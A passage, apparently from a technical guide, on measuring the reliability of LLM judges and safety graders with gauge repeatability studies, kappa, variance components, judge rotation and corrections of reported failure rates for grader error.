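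The two estimates are usually close, but their uncertainties differ. Benchmark accuracy is uncertain only because the system might answer the same questions differently if run again, while generalized accuracy is also uncertain because another sample of questions might have been easier or harder. The usual standard error, which divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions, is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. NIST compared 22 language models on three benchmarks and notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

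NIST also fitted statistical models that estimate each question's difficulty and each system's ability. These models often gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions. NIST's measures account for error from the questions and from the system's own inconsistency. An LLM grader adds another source of error, which remains even when the questions are fixed.

In Anand's model, treating the questions as fixed moves $\sigma^2_{SQ}/n$ from the error to the signal, because a system's strengths on those questions are now part of what the lab wants to measure. In Brennan's essay example, treating the topics as fixed raises the reliability from 0.74 to 0.88, but the investigator can't then draw conclusions about other topics. For MT-Bench with 30 questions and one judge, treating the questions as fixed would raise the reliability from 0.46 to about 0.56. The system-by-judge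 variance is now the largest part of the error.

The version a lab needs depends on its claim. If it reruns the same 200 known attacks after every update to check that none works again, the set is fixed and the lab can ignore the sampling of questions. If it claims that attacks of this kind succeed 3% of the time, it needs the wider interval for generalized accuracy. That interval is valid only if the 200 attacks resemble a random sample of such attacks, which they don't if the lab kept them because they once worked.

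## Pass/fail verdicts: agreement with itself, with other judges and with the truth

Many safety evaluations need a yes/no verdict, such as whether an attack succeeded. A lab can code "fail" as 1 and "pass" as 0 and calculate variance components as it would for scores, as Messing did, but the results depend heavily on how common failures are. Percent agreement has a worse problem, because it can be very high even when the judges never agree on a single failure.

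### Why rare failures make agreement look high

Suppose two judge models each fail 20 of the same 1,000 responses, but they never fail the same one. They disagree about those 40 responses and both pass the other 960, so their 96% agreement comes entirely from passes.

Like Krippendorff's alpha, Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected if each judge kept its failure rate but chose responses at random. For these two judges, $p_e$ is 0.98² + 0.02² = 0.9608, so

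$$\kappa = \frac{0.96 - 0.9608}{1 - 0.9608} = -0.02$$

They agree slightly less than chance would predict. If they had shared 10 of their 20 failures, agreement would have risen only from 96% to 98%, but kappa would have risen to 0.49.

Kappa still depends on how common failures are. Suppose a grader fails 90% of truly failing responses (its true positive rate) and 2% of acceptable ones (its false positive rate), and its mistakes on different calls are independent. Two calls to this grader would compare as follows:

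| | Half of responses truly fail | 2% truly fail |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two calls | 89% | 96% |
| Kappa | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Percent GRR | 47 | 76 |

The grader is equally good in both columns, but as failures become rarer, agreement improves while kappa and percent GRR get worse. Kappa and percent GRR always improve or worsen together here, because kappa equals the intraclass correlation when two calls have the same failure rate. The variance of a yes/no verdict is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of "fail" verdicts, so there is little variance to explain when almost everything passes.

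The true and false positive rates don't depend on how common failures are, provided the cases stay equally difficult. This makes them better figures to report, but a lab can calculate them only if it knows which responses truly fail.

### The factory study for pass/fail gauges

Factories have the same problem with go/no-go gauges, and AIAG's manual describes a separate study for them. In its example, three inspectors each judge 50 parts three times. The team picks about a quarter of the parts from near each specification limit, because inspectors seldom disagree about the rest. The team then uses a more precise instrument to establish which parts are really defective. Where none exists, AIAG suggests using experts.

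The study gives three figures for each inspector. Effectiveness is the share of parts that the inspector judges correctly on every trial. The miss rate is the share of decisions on defective parts that pass them, or one minus the true positive rate. The false alarm rate is the share of decisions on good parts that reject them, which is the false positive rate. AIAG's manual gives these guidelines:

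| | Effectiveness | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | At least 90% | At most 2% | At most 5% |
| Marginal | At least 80% | At most 5% | At most 10% |
| Unacceptable | Below 80% | Above 5% | Above 10% |

SPC for Excel's *Attribute Gage R&R Studies Part 2* (2010) works through an example with 30 parts, 9 of them defective. One inspector, Bob, makes the right decision 85 times out of 90, or 94% of the time, but his effectiveness is only 83%, because a part counts as correct only if he judges it correctly in all three trials. More trials would lower his effectiveness further, so effectiveness figures are comparable only between studies with the same number of trials. Bob's false alarm rate of 4.8% is acceptable, but his miss rate of 7.4% is too high.

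These studies are too small to test a 2% limit on misses. Bob makes 27 decisions on defective parts, so a single miss would give a rate of 3.7%. AIAG's example has 48 such decisions, and one miss would still give a rate of 2.1%. Even with no misses in 48 independent decisions, the true miss rate could be 6%, and these 48 are not fully independent because they cover only 16 parts.

AIAG admits that the guidelines rest on individual beliefs about what is acceptable, not on theory, and advises basing the decision on the consequences of errors. The guidelines are stricter about misses than about false alarms, which is sensible for most safety graders too. Kappa doesn't separate the two kinds of error. One inspector in AIAG's example has a kappa of 0.77 against the reference decisions, which is good by AIAG's rule of thumb (above 0.75), but misses 12.5% of defects.

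In Zhu's test with science answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 was wrong on only 4.7% of its checklist verdicts, but in almost all of those errors it accepted a claim that was absent. It accepted 10.4% of absent claims and rejected 0.1% of present ones. By AIAG's guidelines, its miss rate would be far too high and its false alarm rate acceptable. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so rewriting a few lines might remove many errors.

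When failures are rare, most of the failures a grader reports can be false alarms, even if it seldom fails a good output. AIAG calculates that if 0.27% of parts are defective, an inspector who catches 93.8% of defects and wrongly rejects 2% of good parts will be right about only 11% of the rejected parts. A lab that tests a system with few failures therefore has to correct the measured failure rate for grader error.

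### Variance components for yes/no verdicts

A lab that still wants variance components can fit a logistic mixed model, which describes the log-odds of a "fail" verdict instead of the verdict itself:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{fail})}{1-P(\text{fail})} = \mu + C_i + J_j + (CJ)_{ij}$$

The symbols have the same meanings as in the model for scores. This model has no separate term for repeats because it treats each verdict as a random draw with the given probability. On the log-odds scale, this randomness has a fixed variance of $\pi^2/3$, or about 3.29. Hardy and colleagues use such a model for AI agents because the usual normal approximation is especially misleading when nearly all results are passes or nearly all are fails.

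The intraclass correlation is then the case variance divided by the sum of all the components, including 3.29. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives the simplest version, which has a single random effect. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) fitted this kind of model to 100,668 altered prompts, where the outcome was whether a judge's verdict flipped. The variance between the 972 items was 0.66, so the intraclass correlation was 0.66 / (0.66 + 3.29) = 0.17. Some items were more prone to flips than others, but most of the remaining variation was within items.

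The 3.29 comes from the model, not from measured repeat noise, so a percent GRR calculated this way isn't comparable with one for scores. The fit can also break down if a judge gives identical verdicts on every repeat, as it may at temperature zero. The model includes some randomness in each verdict, so perfectly consistent disagreements between judges can push the estimated interaction toward infinity. The model can help a lab find where disagreement comes from, but not which verdicts are correct.

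### What each kind of agreement can prove

A grader can agree with itself on repeated calls, with other judge models, or with reference labels. The AIAG manual also distinguishes these kinds of agreement. After calculating kappa between the inspectors, it notes that the result doesn't measure how well they separate good parts from bad.

If two judges give different pass/fail verdicts on 40% of responses, one of them is wrong each time, so their average accuracy can't exceed 80%. Agreement doesn't limit accuracy in the same way, because two judges that always agree could both be right every time or wrong every time. High accuracy does guarantee some agreement. If two sets of verdicts each match the truth on 95% of responses, they must match each other on at least 90%.

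Testing only whether a grader repeats its own verdicts can therefore rule out a bad grader but can't show that a grader is good. *Gage R&R (Repeatability & Reproducibility)*, a guide from the software vendor 1factory, recommends retraining an inspector whose repeated verdicts match on fewer than 90% of parts. A judge model can easily pass that test and still be wrong about most of the cases that matter.

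### Consistent judges that are wrong

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judge models from nine providers on three benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 judgments in 118 runs. The judges ran at temperature zero and chose the better of two responses. For the consistency tests, the researchers turned off caching and repeated each evaluation three to five times.

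Of the 16 judges that took both the consistency and bias tests, Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992, and the most biased toward one position. When pairs were shown in both orders, its choices split about 69 to 31 between the two positions, whereas an unbiased judge's would split evenly. Its kappa was only 0.289 on JudgeBench, where the labels record objective correctness. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also both consistent and biased, with a reliability of 0.988 and a split of about 62 to 38. A preference for one position makes a judge more repeatable because it settles close cases the same way each time.

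The researchers also found that agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, agreed with people on 85.1% of comparisons but had a kappa of 0.484. Correction for chance doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. Norman and colleagues put chance agreement at about one third, which would turn 85.1% into a kappa of 0.78. Their agreement figure excludes comparisons that people called a tie. If kappa includes them, that difference could account for much of the gap.

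A judge that does well on one benchmark may do badly on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth by kappa on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues recommend testing a judge on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness. They also recommend reporting kappa, swapping the answer order, repeating the calls and, when reliability exceeds 0.95, checking that position bias is below 0.10. The 0.10 limit seems arbitrary, since it would allow a split of nearly 60 to 40, but the check takes little compute and needs no reference labels.

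In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) compared two small judge models with nine human raters. Both groups scored 300 responses from 0 to 100, with three repeats for each model.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score on all three repeats | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average score compared with people | +23.0 | +9.5 |

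The more consistent judge agreed less with people. The two judges also correlated more with each other, at 0.531, than either did with the human average. Human disagreement can't explain this, because the correlation between pairs of human raters averaged 0.967, which is unusually high for people scoring text. The study shows that a judge can be almost perfectly repeatable and still agree poorly with people. It gives little indication of how large the gap would be for a current grader, because both judges are old and small and the responses came from GPT-2, a much weaker model.

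Taking a majority vote over more repeats can make a wrong verdict more likely. Feng and colleagues point out that a majority vote is accurate only if the individual calls lean toward the right answer, and variance components don't show whether they do. If a single call is right 40% of the time on some response, the majority of eleven independent calls is right only about 25% of the time.

### Errors that the whole panel shares

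Using several judge models helps only if they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine judges from seven model families whether, in each of 1,000 sentence pairs, the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if errors were independent. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges.

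The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On a second dataset, the best judge was right 84.2% of the time and the panel 77.7%. Methods that give better judges more weight closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy predicted if the judges' errors were independent. A lab might do better with its best judge alone, but it needs reference labels to identify that judge.

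*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate their shared errors. In one example, ten judges voted on 100 pairs of responses. Treating the 1,000 votes as independent gave a test statistic of 2.03, just above the usual significance threshold of 1.96, but treating each pair as one observation gave 1.52.

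Even a different kind of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested three LLM judges on 84 cases that a specialised decision model had got wrong with high confidence. The LLM judges repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected.

### Looking for errors behind agreement

The risk score that Ba and colleagues give each panel verdict is an attempt to find such errors without reference labels. To calculate it, they model the probability that each judge assigns to one of two answers:

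$$\log\frac{p_{ijc}}{1-p_{ijc}} = a_j q_i + b_j + \delta_c + \kappa_{jc} + \epsilon_{ijc}$$

Here $q_i$ is the panel's underlying preference on item $i$, $a_j$ is how strongly judge $j$ responds to it, and $b_j$ is the judge's general tendency to favour that answer. A changed condition $c$, such as a swapped answer order or a stricter rubric, moves all judges by $\delta_c$ and judge $j$ by a further $\kappa_{jc}$. The residual is $\epsilon_{ijc}$.

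To check one judge, they estimate $q_i$ from the other judges' answers and predict the probability that this judge should have given. The risk score combines three percentiles among unlabelled reference items, for the panel's uncertainty ($z_U$), the mismatch between predicted and stated probabilities ($z_C$) and the effect of the changed conditions ($z_S$):

$$1 - \left[(1-z_U)(1-z_C)(1-z_S)\right]^{1/3}$$

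A single extreme percentile brings the risk score close to 1. In one Chatbot Arena comparison, every judge preferred one answer and people preferred the other. A count of the judges' votes would show no risk, but the risk score was 0.967 because the verdict was unusually sensitive to the answer order.

Whenever at least 80% of the judges agreed, the method also separated right from wrong verdicts better than four simpler measures on all five benchmarks, though the results on the two smallest benchmarks varied a lot. In a stricter test, the researchers compared only items on which exactly the same judges had voted the same way. The method's score ranked a wrong verdict as riskier than a right one 69% of the time, compared with 62% for the best simpler measure. Counting votes could do no better than 50%.

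This is an improvement, but it would still miss many confident errors. On LLMBar, an instruction-following benchmark, the score was barely better than chance when the panel's average confidence was at least 80%. The method also requires the judges' output probabilities, which most of the providers in Norman and colleagues' study don't expose.

Ba and colleagues acknowledge that a low risk score doesn't guarantee a correct verdict when judges share systematic errors. The variance model shows why no amount of extra data from the same judges would solve this. Suppose every judge makes the same error $B_i$ on case $i$, whatever the wording or answer order. If the true difference between that case and the average is $T_i$, every grade contains the sum

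$$C_i = T_i + B_i$$

The grades would be the same if the true difference were $T_i + B_i$ and the judges made no error. A gauge study without reference labels therefore cannot detect an error that all the judges share under every condition it tests.

A lab can detect some shared errors without labels by making a change that should not affect the verdicts. If all the judges favour the first answer, swapping the order of the answers will reveal it. But if they all overlook a dangerous dose in a medical answer, rewording the grading prompt may not change their verdicts, and finding the error requires someone who knows the correct dose.

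### When people disagree about the right label

A factory can settle whether a shaft is too wide by measuring it with a better instrument, but reference labels for harmfulness usually come from people, who also disagree. Kohli chose equal numbers of sentence pairs with low, medium and high human disagreement, so some of the judges' "errors" may be reasonable answers that a large minority of annotators also gave. In the study of the decision model's 84 confident errors, the human raters were unanimous on only 17. Those 17 are strong evidence of shared mistakes, but the other 67 are weaker evidence because the raters disagreed.

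Disagreement between people can also limit how well any judge appears to perform. The best kappa in Norman and colleagues' study was 0.875 on JudgeBench, which has objective labels, but 0.511 on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences. Inconsistent preferences and the treatment of ties may explain part of the difference, so the judges weren't necessarily much worse on MT-Bench.

Label errors matter most when failures are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 responses truly fail, and the reviewers find all 20 but also wrongly fail 1% of the acceptable ones. The reference labels then contain about 30 failures. A perfect grader would pass the 10 mislabelled responses and appear to have a miss rate of 33%.

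A lab can limit this problem by having several reviewers label each response without seeing the grader's verdict. It can then calculate separate miss and false alarm rates for the cases on which the reviewers agreed. If the grader's verdict differs from theirs in those cases, it is much more likely to be a real error. If the reviewers disagreed with each other, the rubric may be unclear, and the lab should settle what it means before counting the grader's verdict as a mistake.

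## Designing the study and spending the calls

A lab should decide what it wants to claim before it plans a gauge study, because the claim determines which sources of error the study has to vary. A claim about one specific judge model's grades requires only varying the cases and repeating the grading. A claim about the chatbot being graded also requires varying the judge model and the wording of the grading prompt. If the lab will use the grades to block individual responses, it needs to know the error of a single grade.

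### Choosing cases, judges and prompts

The cases should come from the responses the grader will score in use. They should cover every type of request that matters to the claim and include some responses near the pass mark, where errors change decisions. Every judge model should grade every case under every wording so the lab can separate the interactions among model, case and wording.

The lab should include only judge models and wordings that it might actually use. Including a weak judge that nobody would choose makes the grader look worse than it is, and including three versions of one model makes it look better than it is.

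Messing recommends a pilot with at least 30 cases. Running 30 cases with one judge model, two wordings and three repeats takes 180 calls and costs less than a dollar. That is enough to show which source of error is largest. Three wordings and five repeats give usable estimates of how much each source contributes. To estimate how much judges disagree about particular cases, the lab also needs to run a second judge model on at least some of them.

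To test how well a pilot predicts a full study, Messing took 30 of the 150 cases and three of the five wordings from the experiment with political texts. The small sample ranked the variance components correctly for both ratings and forced choices. Its projection of the full study's variance was within 6% for forced choices but 26% too low for ratings. A real pilot might do worse, since this one was part of the data it was predicting. Borrowing estimates from a different model is also risky. In simulations, 9% to 13% of the time, it led to the wrong advice about what to add.

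### Making the calls

Suppose the lab calls one judge model only on Monday and another only on Tuesday. If a provider changes something on Monday night, the change will look like a difference between the judges. Mixing the calls in random order across both days avoids this.

A convenient plan is to run every combination of case, judge and wording once per session, in a new random order each time. Each session then supplies one repeat, and the lab can compare session averages. Zhu and Zhang found about as much disagreement within a day as between days, so the main reason to spread sessions over several days is to catch changes at the provider.

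For every call, the lab should save the exact request, the unedited reply, the model name returned with it, the time, the response identifier and the number of retries. It should also switch off any caching of replies.

A short test should check that each setting works, because the provider's documentation may be wrong. Zhu and Zhang found four contradictions between documentation and behaviour. In one, a model exceeded a documented limit on reply length 39-fold. They also lost a session of 100 calls because a setting meant to turn off the model's reasoning never reached the provider, and every reply hit the length limit before giving a verdict. In another run, a script meant to enforce a two-hour gap between sessions failed to recognise the request labels and let the next session start after about ten minutes. Their remedy is to make such checks stop the run whenever they can't parse their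 input.

### Freezing the limits after a pilot

The lab should simulate a limit before adopting it. Under Zhu and Zhang's rule, a limit is useful if it passes a good instrument at least 90% of the time and a bad one at most 10% of the time.

In the worked example, suppose the lab wants to limit how much its judge models differ in general strictness. It considers a panel good if the standard deviation of strictness is 0.1 points and bad if it is 0.45. With three judges, ten cases and three repeats, a limit that passes the good panel 90% of the time also passes the bad one about a quarter of the time. With ten judges, the bad panel would pass less than 1% of the time.

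With the same 90 grades, a limit of 0.15 on the repeat variance would pass a grader with a true variance of 0.10 about 99% of the time and one with 0.20 about 7% of the time. A lab with three judges can therefore set a meaningful limit for repeatability, but it should report the differences in strictness without a pass mark.

Once the limits work in simulation, the lab should commit to them, and to the number of calls per case, the rule for combining the results and the treatment of unreadable replies. After that, it has to keep every grade. If the lab calls the grader again until two verdicts agree, or takes a majority vote only after a single call gave an unwelcome result, the data will depend on the answer it wanted.

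The choice of grader should be final too. In one of Messing's simulations, a developer who tried ten configurations and reported the best one gained 0.26 points on a five-point scale. Averaging over three judges reduced this gain by 30%, and averaging over both three judges and five wordings reduced it by 46%. With a single judge, averaging over eight wordings reduced it by only 12%.

### Projecting the error of a single grade

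With variance components from the pilot, the lab can project the error of designs that it hasn't run. Averaging divides each component by the number of independent draws of it in the average. If $m$ judge models each grade a case $r$ times under one wording, the error variance of the average grade is

$$\sigma^2_{error} = \frac{\sigma^2_J + \sigma^2_{CJ}}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2_E}{mr}$$

Percent GRR is then $100\sqrt{\sigma^2_{error}/(\sigma^2_C + \sigma^2_{error})}$. With the components from the worked example (1.65 for cases, 0.05 for judges, 0.10 for the interaction and 0.20 for repeats), this gives:

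| Judge models | Calls to each | Calls per case | Error variance | Percent GRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.350 | 41.8 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.217 | 34.1 |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.150 | 28.9 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.117 | 25.7 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 0.072 | 20.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.039 | 15.2 |
| 21 | 1 | 21 | 0.017 | 10.0 |

One call to each of three judges gives a grade with lower error variance than any number of calls to one judge, because repeated calls reduce only the repeat noise, not the differences between judges. One call to each of two judges gives an error variance of 0.175, and matching that with a single judge takes eight calls.

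The last row is probably out of reach, because the formula assumes that the judges' errors are independent. Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to only about two independent ones. If the same were true here, adding judges would stop helping long before the twenty-first.

The projection also leaves out any source of error that the pilot didn't vary. Suppose, as before, that 0.15 of the case variance is really case-by-wording variance and that wording alone adds 0.05. With three judges and one shared wording, percent GRR is then 41.8 instead of 25.7. If each judge gets a different wording, it falls to 33.0 with no extra calls. Giving each judge its own wording is fine for routine grading, but in the gauge study every judge needs to use every wording, or the lab can't separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the wording.

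### Projecting the error of an average

An average over $n$ cases has a different error variance:

$$\frac{\sigma^2_C}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_J}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{CJ}}{nm} + \frac{\sigma^2_E}{nmr}$$

The differences between cases now count as error. Suppose the lab can afford 600 calls. It could spend them in any of these ways:

| Design | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|
| One judge, 200 cases, three calls each | 0.243 |
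| One judge, 600 cases, one call each | 0.231 |
| Three judges, each grading the same 200 cases | 0.159 |
| Three judges, each grading a different 200 of 600 cases | 0.141 |

In both designs with one judge, that judge's strictness contributes a standard deviation of 0.22 points no matter how many cases the lab adds. The comparison counts only grading calls, so the third design may be the better choice if the system's responses are expensive to produce.

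Messing compared 360 possible designs of the safety benchmark in the same way. The usual design has one judge grade 141 cases once under one wording, which takes 141 calls. Using three judges and three wordings took nine times as many calls and cut the standard error by 49%. The full experiment, with five wordings, three judges and eight repeats, took 120 times as many calls as the usual design and reduced the standard error by only a further 3%. Beyond about 1,000 calls, adding more reduced the standard error very little. On the same budget, a lab could still lower the standard error by 9% by grading fewer cases with more judges.

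Repeats were also an inefficient use of calls in Messing's test with MMLU, where code marked the systems' answers against a key. When each question was asked three times, two thirds of the calls were repeats. Asking each question once was more efficient, but the error stopped falling after all 200 questions had been used. Using the remaining calls for other wordings cut the error to about half that of the usual single-wording design.

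The standard error must include the judge and wording terms. Messing simulated a lab that picks one wording, judge and temperature at random and calculates its 95% interval only from the scatter between cases. The interval contained the true average 45% of the time with 20 cases, but only 5% with 2,000.

When the simulated lab averaged over three wordings and included their variance, coverage stayed near 52%. Adding three judges raised it to about 84%, and adding three temperatures brought it to roughly the intended 95%. Messing set the three effects to similar sizes to make the pattern clear, so a real grader's coverage could fall faster or more slowly.

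### Rotating the judges

The last design in the 600-call table uses a rotation that Zhu and colleagues call CyclicJudge. The lab shuffles the cases and deals them to the judges in turn, so the first goes to judge A, the second to B, the third to C and the fourth to A again. Each judge grades the same number of cases, so the judges' offsets from the panel average cancel. This takes one call per case, the same as with a single judge. Shuffling is essential because one judge could get all the medical questions if the list were ordered.

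If the lab only wants to estimate the average of this particular panel, the standard error for the rotation in the table drops from 0.141 to 0.057 points.

Zhu and colleagues also compare ways to spend several calls on one question. Suppose the lab can make five calls. It could have all five judges grade one answer, or have the system write five answers and send each to a randomly chosen judge. With rotation, the system also writes five answers, but each judge grades exactly one. Leaving out the differences between questions, the error variance for $B$ calls on each of $n$ questions is:

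| Allocation | Error variance times $nB$ | Value for Qwen on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| All five judges on each answer | $5\sigma^2_A + \sigma^2_R$ | 2.82 |
| A random judge for each answer | $\sigma^2_A + \sigma^2_J + \sigma^2_R$ | 2.70 |
| Rotation | $\sigma^2_A + \sigma^2_R$ | 1.75 |

Here $\sigma^2_A$ is the variance between repeated answers to the same question, $\sigma^2_J$ is the variance between judges, and $\sigma^2_R$ is the residual variance. Rotation is never worse than the other two, because it averages over as many answers as possible without adding noise from the choice of judge. Across the five systems on MT-Bench, rotation had 27% to 40% less variance than random assignment.

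Rotation also gave more stable rankings. With five calls per question, a single judge's top system differed from the full panel's 51% of the time. The figure was 33% with random judges, 27% with all five judges on each answer and 20% with rotation. On MindEval, where the systems were easier to separate, a single judge picked a different winner 20% of the time and the other three methods never did.

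Rotation doesn't cancel disagreement about particular cases or a bias that all the judges share. The method also assumes that every judge costs about the same. Because each answer gets only one grade, a lab can't use the rotated grades to separate repeat noise from disagreement between judges. The lab should therefore run a small crossed study first, then rotate the judges in the larger evaluation.

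### When repeats are worth buying

Repeats are the right choice when the lab needs one particular judge's verdict on a single case. A contract or published protocol may name the judge, or privacy rules may allow only a model on the lab's own servers. The judge's strictness is then part of how the grade is defined, and repeat noise is the only error left. In the worked example, the standard deviation of that noise is 0.45 points for one call, 0.26 for the average of three and 0.15 for the average of nine.

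Repeated calls also help when a judge is close to indifferent between two verdicts, because one call is then little better than a coin toss. Zhu and Zhang's judge gave an identical ranking of ten candidates about 80% of the time when it repeated the task. They simulated combining several rankings by giving each candidate points for its place in each one. Two combined rankings were identical 94% of the time when each used three calls, 98% with five and 99.9% with nine.

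Most cases don't need that many calls. A lab could call the judge three times on every case, and eight more times only if those verdicts differ. It has to set this rule in advance and count all eleven verdicts. The rule will miss some close cases, since a judge that splits 60 to 40 gives three identical verdicts 28% of the time.

If the verdicts remain split, a person should look at the case. Messing compared three judge models with nine human raters on 50 responses about state institutions, using 45 combinations of judge, wording and temperature. The verdicts always matched the human majority on the third of cases where they varied least, but only 55% of the time on the third where they varied most. Averaging over judges and temperatures corrected only a small part of the error, raising overall accuracy from 76% to 80%.

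### Testing the grader with planted changes

To catch a grader that is consistently wrong, the lab can edit some responses in ways that should change the verdict and others in ways that should not. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes free software from the research organisation RAND that automates this.

In one test, a language model rewrites a response to clearly break the rubric, and the judge should change its verdict. In others, the software adds blank lines or spaces, paraphrases the response, or makes it longer or shorter without changing its content, and the judge should give the same grade. The software can also send identical copies to measure repeat noise, write new responses for each level of a scale, and edit the record of an AI agent's actions to add or remove a violation. A person can accept, correct or reject each altered case before it goes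 to the judges.

That review matters most for agents. When the software added violations to 16 agent transcripts, reviewers had to correct 14 of them, mainly because the editing model's safety training interfered. For the three benchmarks without agents, they accepted the changes as they were.

Dev and colleagues tested four judge models on each of four benchmarks, and none was reliable on all of them. Three of the benchmarks included layout changes, and on two of those the judges did worse on layout changes than on any others. The judges were less reliable when scoring essays from 1 to 6 than when giving yes/no verdicts on safety. One judge gave the expected score to only 40% of the paraphrased essays.

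The software compares each verdict with an expected label, so these scores mix the judge's disagreement with the label and its sensitivity to changes to the essay. A judge that disagreed with the label on the original essay would probably fail the paraphrase test too, even if paraphrasing had no effect on its grades. A lab can separate the two problems by also comparing the judge's grades before and after the change.

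The samples were small, with ten cases in each of three benchmarks and sixteen in the fourth. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of the 16 violations in agent transcripts, and the other three judges each caught 14. A three-transcript gap is too small to rank the judges, but Claude Opus 4.5's five misses are a good reason to read those transcripts before using it to monitor agents.

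## Claims that failures are rarer than a stated limit

A developer may want to claim that its chatbot gives dangerous answers less than 1% of the time. Repeat noise mostly averages out of a mean score, but random errors in pass/fail verdicts cancel out only if wrongful fails and wrongful passes are equally common. When a system rarely fails, nearly all its responses are acceptable, and a grader can misjudge those only by failing them.

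Suppose a chatbot truly fails 0.1% of the time and its grader flips 1% of verdicts at random. On average, 100,000 responses will include 100 real failures, and the grader will catch 99 of them. It will also wrongly mark 999 of the 99,900 acceptable responses as failures. The expected reported rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. Grading a million responses would narrow the error bar but leave the expected rate unchanged.

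Calling the grader three times on each response and taking the majority verdict helps if the flips are independent. The majority would be wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the reported failure rate would fall to 0.13%. Repeated calls would not remove errors that the grader makes consistently.

### Correcting the reported rate

The reported rate depends on three quantities. Let $\theta$ be the true failure rate, TPR the grader's true positive rate and FPR its false positive rate. A share $\theta$ of responses truly fail, and the grader catches TPR of them. The remaining $1-\theta$ are acceptable, and the grader wrongly fails FPR of those. The expected reported rate $p$ is the sum:

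$$p = \text{TPR}\cdot\theta + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the true rate:

$$\theta = \frac{p - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for LLM graders, using specificity (one minus the false positive rate). In the example, (0.01098 − 0.01) / (0.99 − 0.01) gives back 0.1%.

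The correction is exact when the lab knows the judge's true and false positive rates and the two differ. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the extreme case of a judge that approves every response. Every system then gets the same score, however good it is, and the judge's two rates are equal, so the correction would divide by zero.

False alarms and misses cancel out when the true failure rate equals FPR / (1 − TPR + FPR). The grader reports too many failures below that rate and too few above it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. The judge's true positive rate was 87.1% and its false positive rate was 3.2%, so its errors cancel out at a rate of about 20%. Correcting for these errors changed reported rates near 20% by less than one percentage point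 but had a larger effect on rates of 5 to 8%. For example, the correction reduces a reported 5% to 2.1%.

False positives and false negatives can cancel out, making a grader look more accurate than it is. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge model made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives when checking whether recommended items existed in a catalogue, but these 24 errors moved the overall rate by only 4 percentage points. For one catalogue, the researchers had three labelled examples of items that didn't exist, which left one of the judge's error rates almost unknown. Three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue came out below zero.

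A negative corrected rate means the grader failed fewer responses than its estimated false positive rate predicts. That estimate may be too high by chance, or the reference cases may be harder to grade than the test cases. Reporting the result as zero would hide the problem. A correction based on poor estimates can be worse than no correction. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites epidemiological work from 2003 in which the corrected estimate sometimes had a larger mean squared error than the raw one.

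### Testing a system against a limit

A corrected estimate of the failure rate can fall below the limit by chance, so a lab needs stronger evidence to claim that failures are rarer than the limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the correction into a statistical test. The test assumes that the failure rate is at or above the limit, and the system passes only if the data make that assumption implausible.

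The lab needs two random samples of responses from the same source. People label a small sample, and the grader judges it too, which gives estimates of the grader's error rates. The grader alone judges a large sample. The lab then converts the limit $L$ into the rate that the grader would report for a system exactly at the limit:

$$L' = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,L$$

The system passes if its reported rate is below a stricter threshold. For a 5% risk of passing a system that is exactly at the limit, the threshold is

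$$c = L' - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{L'(1-L')}{n} + \frac{L^2\,\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{n_1} + \frac{(1-L)^2\,\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{n_0}}$$

$n$ is the number of responses that only the grader judged, $n_1$ the number of truly failing reference cases and $n_0$ the number of acceptable ones. The three terms under the root are the uncertainties in the reported rate, the true positive rate and the false positive rate. The margin works like the guard band for single grades, except that it also covers the lab's uncertainty about its grader.

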